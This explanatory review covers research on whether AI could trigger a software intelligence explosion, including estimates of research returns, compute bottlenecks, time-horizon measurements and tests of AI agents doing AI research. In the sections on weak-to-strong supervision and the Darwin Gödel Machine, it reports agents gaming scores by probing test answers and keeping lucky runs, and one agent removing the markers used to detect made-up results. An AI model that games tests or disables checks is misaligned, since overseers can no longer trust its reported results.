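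To estimate the jump in the pace of software progress, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 when asked for the total, and 28 when asked about each source of gains separately. Other researchers guessed how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of their compute, which implies a speed-up of 21. The growth model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by then. All of these numbers are opinions or products of the model, since no company has ever had 900 times its usual research labour.

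The result also depends heavily on the assumption that software has supplied half of recent progress. If software had supplied a quarter, three years of overall progress would require a 12-fold speed-up in software progress, and only about 35% of the range would qualify.

The median r of 1.2 is derived from a single measurement of progress in computer vision. That measurement was adjusted five times, up to about 4 and then back down, based partly on other data and partly on judgement. Because r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits, it drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. Progress then slows, although it may remain far faster than today. If the limits were further away, the acceleration would last longer.

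That distance is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI to automate AI research will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning, with a range from 100 to a million times. They then estimate how far human learning is from the optimum. For example, people spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their work, and the brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train well. Multiplying such factors gives a further improvement of up to 10^14-fold, which they cut to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. The largest improvement in training efficiency they found in past data was about 100-fold, over three years.

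The authors concede most of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". It doesn't describe how AI would improve software, and it leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach to AI or a sudden end to progress with the current one. Holding compute fixed makes the result too cautious, since companies would probably keep adding chips. But the model also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If it can't, fixed compute could stop an explosion that the model allows.

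### Speeding up before full automation

AI already does part of the work, so progress should speed up gradually, and a sudden jump on the day of full automation is a simplification. Davidson modelled the gradual speed-up in a 2023 report that also covered research on chips and growing investment in compute. In a variant of their 2025 simulation, Davidson and Houlden let AI's contribution grow over five years, from a 10% boost to the full speed-up. More than three years of progress then fit into one year in 59% of runs, and more than ten years in 32%. The second figure is much higher than in the original simulation, but they attribute this to the starting values. The variant begins earlier, when more easy improvements remain, so they give it a higher r and a longer distance to the limits.

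Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead when AI's help would be enough to make progress accelerate without growth in compute or human staff. This can happen before full automation. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so r is roughly 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to at least double research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

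Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect.

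However, this is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the effect of each point has been rising. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

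Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, total compute falls only by half. The acceleration then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures.

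Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even if people still have to do some tasks. For software alone, Tadepalli calculates how much the remaining human tasks limit research. Under Amdahl's law, if people still did a tenth of the tasks, the gain would be at most tenfold. But the law assumes that no task can substitute for another, and research tasks partly can. For example, a team that can run many experiments can manage with less careful planning. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times the output of the human staff alone.

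That limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates how quickly by using AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the AI completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. On his central estimates, each doubling of research effort raises the limit about 11-fold, far more than the doubling an explosion requires. It also makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run, which is barely enough.

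Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. He also leaves out compute for experiments and models AI that outperforms the best human researchers only as cheaper labour. He has more confidence in his finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it is in 80% of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

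## What past research data say about returns and compute

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, from a field's history because they can't observe it directly. They compare data on software efficiency, such as how much less compute a program needs each year to get the same result, with data on research effort, such as the number of people working in the field. If both have grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubles in efficiency every year while the workforce doubles every two years, r is 2.

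### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The method comes from the economics of growth. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied several fields, including farming, drug development and computer chips, and found that steady progress had required more and more research. They also found that productivity in the US economy as a whole grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and his co-authors estimate 0.32. With either figure, doubling research effort raises productivity by at most a quarter.

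If AI research had returns like these, the feedback loop would fade quickly. But the estimate is uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the growth equation to the same data and could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so closely that 66 years of data pin down λ and β separately only about as well as three independent observations would. It would be strange if research had no effect, so it remains plausible that ideas are getting harder to find, but that conclusion depends on assuming research has an effect as well as on the data.

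### Estimates for software

Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues estimated r in four areas of computer science, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
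| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges also include values well below it. The ranges are wide because each estimate uses a single measurement of progress, the average improvement over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues started with a very wide range for r, likely between 0.03 and 37, and calculated how far that one measurement should narrow it.

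The highest estimate, for the solvers that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, has the weakest support. The two-year doubling time comes from a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware, which has traditionally doubled in efficiency every two years.

Chess has the best data. Erdil and colleagues estimated efficiency from 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, made between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to the two series gives only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The division is reliable only when both series have settled into steady growth, and here its answer is almost three times too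 high. The fitted estimate is still not clearly below 1. Because the effort series counts tests rather than people, this estimate measures the returns to running more experiments.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI. Using published papers as the measure of effort, they got a central estimate of about 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 3.2. They also made estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

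Papers are a poor measure of research inside an AI company, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Compute took an estimated two thirds of the research budget. With staff and compute weighted by their shares of that budget, research effort grew slightly more than threefold a year, which puts r just under 1.

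Both figures are based on a measure of research effort that includes compute, but in a software intelligence explosion only the labour would grow. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the labour alone raises the total by just 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which brings all the central estimates below 1.

This correction greatly changes forecasts. Chan and colleagues reached their figure of 17 months for a tenfold acceleration by averaging Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected estimates. Dividing their r of 1.4 by three gives about 0.5, and at that value progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden made a milder correction by giving labour and compute equal weight.

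The newest estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, puts r at roughly 1, based on software efficiency, staff and experimental compute all tripling each year. The highest estimate of software progress they list is tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which would raise r to 2.1 if effort grew at the same rate as before. But their measure of effort leaves out the compute that companies now use to run AI researchers and programmers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than calculated.

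### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The largest practical problem is deciding whose work counts as effort. Bloom and co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because so many different kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI has the same problem, because transformers use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language-model papers would therefore leave out some of the research transformers rely on, and counting only OpenAI's staff would leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that staff and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, including universities would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

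It is also unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The size of the automated workforce depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run, but existing estimates measure how much compute it takes to train one. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for both. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better tools, which would raise r. The models behind the estimates assume that a gain in ability is worth a proportional number of extra workers, and r would be higher if it is worth more.

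Finally, compute and labour have grown together throughout the history of deep learning. If bigger experiments and training runs produced some of the progress that researchers attribute to better ideas, past data overstate what labour could do with a fixed stock of chips. These problems together make it impossible to tell from the data whether r is 0.5 or 2.

### The compute objection

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before might have far more ideas than it could test.

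Economists describe such limits with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). This number measures how easily one input can replace another. With L for research labour, K for compute and R for research output, the formula is:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight α sets how much labour matters compared with compute at the start. Suppose α is 0.5, labour and compute both start at 1, and only labour grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). With a σ of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so even unlimited labour can only double research output. With a σ of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 16.

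| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Whether σ is 0.7 or 1 makes little difference to output when labour grows tenfold, but when labour grows a thousandfold, output is seven times as high if σ is 1. Ordinary research organisations never expand their staff a thousandfold at constant compute, so their data provide little evidence about the effects of such a large increase.

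The ceiling also depends heavily on α. If labour accounts for a third of research effort at the start, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, a σ of 0.8 gives a ceiling of 5 instead of 16.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects the feedback loop. If σ is below 1, research output eventually stops rising, however many automated researchers a company adds. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, and could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of the effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the result depends on the uncorrected r.

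### Data from four AI companies

No one has directly measured σ for AI research. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that estimates from the wider economy correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for US manufacturing to argue that an explosion could end before software became ten times as efficient.

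Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee if labour and compute can easily replace each other, and the ratio should have changed little if they cannot.

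In their first specification, the total amount of research compute is what matters. Each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages came with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6. Because that is far above 1, limited compute would not stop an explosion under this specification.

Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it measures the compute input as research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. It gives a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

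The results conflict because individual calculations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper, which suggests compute can replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in those experiments, companies spent more on them even as the price rose, which suggests they could not do without them.

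The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages and guess which chips each company used. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The study is most useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

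### How much progress depends on scale?

A related question is whether software improvements work equally well at every scale. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They replaced the improved components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

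Together, the changes tested in the study made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design. This is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate gains, because the gains overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements that could not be tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run, and extrapolating to the large runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Developers also found a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that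 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the total gain over the same years might be only 20-fold. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with the same modern design appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

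The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, and their study ends in 2023, before companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. But the experiments are good evidence that past measurements mix the effects of better ideas and larger training runs, which would make existing estimates of r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

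How much too high is less clear. A company in the scenario would still have today's largest data centres, so it would keep the full benefit of transformers and could use any new design at the same scale. It would lose only the extra gains from using existing designs in still larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of what they have, as academic researchers already do.

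### Replies to the compute objection

The strongest reply to the objection is that experiments can come to require less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of automated researchers. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles research output for any value of σ. The ceiling therefore disappears, and the outcome depends on r again.

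This works only if experiments don't have to grow in step with the largest models. Suppose testing an idea takes 1% of the compute of a full training run. Better algorithms make the small run and the large run more efficient by the same factor, so the company can still do only as many tests as before.

Davidson responds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments anyone could run near that scale has fallen. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against the strict version of the objection. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it somewhat, because the growth of the training runs may itself have produced part of the progress measured in those years.

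Researchers can also extrapolate from small models. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the models grew. That could be hard, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small runs, and an even better design might look useless until somebody tried it at scale.

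Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing it more carefully, designing it well and stopping it as soon as it fails. Economic estimates of σ mostly reflect changes in the number of workers, not in how clever they are or how fast they think. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of labour matters a great deal when compute stays the same.

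Davidson has other reasons to distrust figures from the rest of the economy. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use the more plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within weeks.

A reader commenting on Davidson's post objects to the formula itself. If only one slow researcher had ever worked on AI, with today's compute, the same calculation from that starting point with a low σ would show that adding billions of geniuses could speed up progress only about fourfold. Yet today's companies are already far more than four times as fast as that researcher would be. A low ceiling therefore makes sense only if labour and compute are roughly in balance now, which would be a coincidence after years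 in which compute grew much faster than labour.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher with equal weights. He thinks limited compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well stop one later. In a 2025 post, he gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would make training at least 100,000 times as efficient within a year, a much more extreme outcome than compressing a few years of progress into one. The range is his personal judgement, and he describes the post as "thrown together quickly".

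### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones. Another experiment would vary algorithms and training data separately, to show how much past progress came from better data. If better data turned out to be the main source, an explosion driven by software alone would look less likely.

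Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive with human staff, so a company could use AI agents instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, or with both. If they expected little from either change alone but a lot from both, their answers would imply that labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other. These answers would be opinions, but the managers giving them have experience deciding how to divide the budget.

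Only a few companies can afford experiments at the largest scale. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a smaller experiment that tested what happens when researchers spend more on AI labour. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors' work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns declined much more slowly.

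Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that adding AI labour currently does little to strengthen the feedback loop. But the published curve comes from a single run, and the agents' costs include both their own inference and the chips for their experiments. The result therefore can't show whether the agents ran out of good ideas or needed more compute to test them.

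## Tests of AI systems on AI-research tasks

Researchers can measure how well AI systems already do AI research more easily than they can estimate the returns to research, which past data can't settle. Test designers choose a task, such as making a training program run faster, and decide how to score the result. AI systems and skilled people both attempt the task within a time limit, and the people's results serve as a baseline.

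The design of these tests affects their results. An AI that is given a score to raise doesn't have to decide whether that score is worth raising. The time budget can even change who scores higher.

### RE-Bench

In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended engineering tasks from AI research, such as speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large one. The starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. To provide a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

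With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best one, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they made the easy improvements early. After that, extra time helped them much less than it helped the experts.

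That crossover describes the models of 2024. METR later added five of the tasks to a larger set in which every attempt either passes or fails. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 always passed one of the five and passed each of the other four in 0% to 50% of attempts. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed three of those four every time and the last in 86% of attempts (METR, 2026). The task descriptions and solutions are public, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and the company said it had not.

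### Time horizons

Once a model passes nearly everything, a test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. METR therefore places tasks of very different lengths on a single scale, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

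p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the model would complete about a third of 40-hour tasks, but it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model itself may finish them much sooner.

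| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

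The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Those for the recent models may be up to 20% too high because of a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and The Decoder reports the one for an early version of Mythos Preview.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 it has doubled faster, every 131 days according to METR's January 2026 figures. By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

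METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year.

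The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because this removes RE-Bench, on which the model did very well. The 12-hour estimate would also have fallen, to nine hours, if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the curve fitted to its results could then drop more steeply.

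In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

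Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, this makes the more recent progress look more impressive.

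### Reproducing published research

Researchers often have to reproduce a paper's results before building on them. CORE-Bench tests the simplest version of this skill by giving an AI the paper's code and data and having it rerun the code and confirm the findings. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved almost the maximum score 15 months later.

That is a useful skill for an automated researcher, but the original researchers had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code. Newer tests are meant to be closer to everyday research. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers reproduction in several scientific disciplines, and *ARE-bench* (2026) uses researchers' real working sessions and files.

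### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic has run three tests that come closer to the work of its own researchers. In one, which Anthropic repeats with every new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

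Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a gain in real training speed, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Experts have already spent years improving companies' own training code. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code, and Mythos Preview is clearly far better at this task than Opus 4. The comparison with humans is less informative because Anthropic does not report how far a person would get in a week, and RE-Bench showed how much extra time can matter.

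### Weak models supervising strong ones

The second test was a whole research project. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better and made many mistakes. The student had to learn the task from these judgements without also learning the mistakes.

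The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct answers − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A student that gets 65% right has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing hypotheses, training models, analysing the results and sharing findings and code with one another. They recovered 97%, for about $18,000.

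The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while the researchers worked for 112 between them, assuming eight-hour days. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. But the agents chose their own experiments, and $22 per agent-hour is cheap for research.

People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. This supports Salvaggio's worry that copies of one model will have the same ideas. It also suggests that assigning different starting directions is an easy remedy, at least for a problem where somebody can list promising ones in advance.

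The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, so the 97% probably overstates how good their methods were.

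Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then tested a third, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they set up this trial badly, and one failed trial doesn't prove the ideas are useless at scale. Still, the project is much better evidence that agents can raise their score on a fixed test than that their discoveries carry over to the models a company sells.

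### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's third test measures judgement. Its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic went through sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

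Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and about five months later Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With 129 cases, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

These are also the moments when people did worst. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher chooses badly and 20% of the time when the researcher chooses well. As a rough estimate for ordinary work, it would win more often than the researcher only if over two thirds of the researcher's choices were bad, and few researchers choose badly that often. A model like this could be a useful second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when it is right,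 but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

### Systems that have improved AI software

The tests so far measure ability. A few systems have also improved software that AI developers use, and in those cases it matters whether each improvement made the next one easier.

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies an automatic way to score the result. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it and includes the best versions in the prompts for the next round.

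AlphaEvolve made a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini 23% faster on average. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. Because this one is only a small part of training, the speedup shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that many transformers use, by up to 32.5%, and found a way of scheduling jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

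Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's code, so this is a feedback loop, though a very weak one in which engineers chose every target. If each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. DeepMind's team called the gains moderate and said each round takes months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the same month, rewrites the scaffold around its model. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent studies its failures and edits its own code, and the new version joins an archive if it still works. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, including mediocre ones whose descendants might perform better.

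After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, up from 20% at the start. On a second coding test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and the ability to produce several solutions and choose between them. The researchers chose the tests and the rules for running the archive of agents.

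Results were worse when the original agent wrote all the changes than when the improved agents wrote their own, which is some evidence of compounding. But the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, which limits the gains from better tools. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so there is little evidence of what happens over hundreds of rounds. One agent that was supposed to stop making up test results removed the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

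In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. These changes also improved a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, which had a similar goal, the agents' progress roughly levelled off.

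The gains in Karpathy's project added up but did not compound, because the agent made a small model cheaper to train without becoming more capable itself. The agents in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors did not become more capable through their work either. For the loop in the scenario to start, improvements like these have to work on the large models that do the research, and new ones have to arrive faster than the easy ones run out.

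### Work that is hard to score

Tasks that can be scored automatically are easy to use for both testing and training AI. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to judge, as in choosing a research direction. Tests are therefore likely to overstate how good AI is at research.

Even in programming, work that passes a benchmark can be poor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites a study in which many of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench would not have met the projects' standards for acceptance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores of any model on Epoch's capabilities index.

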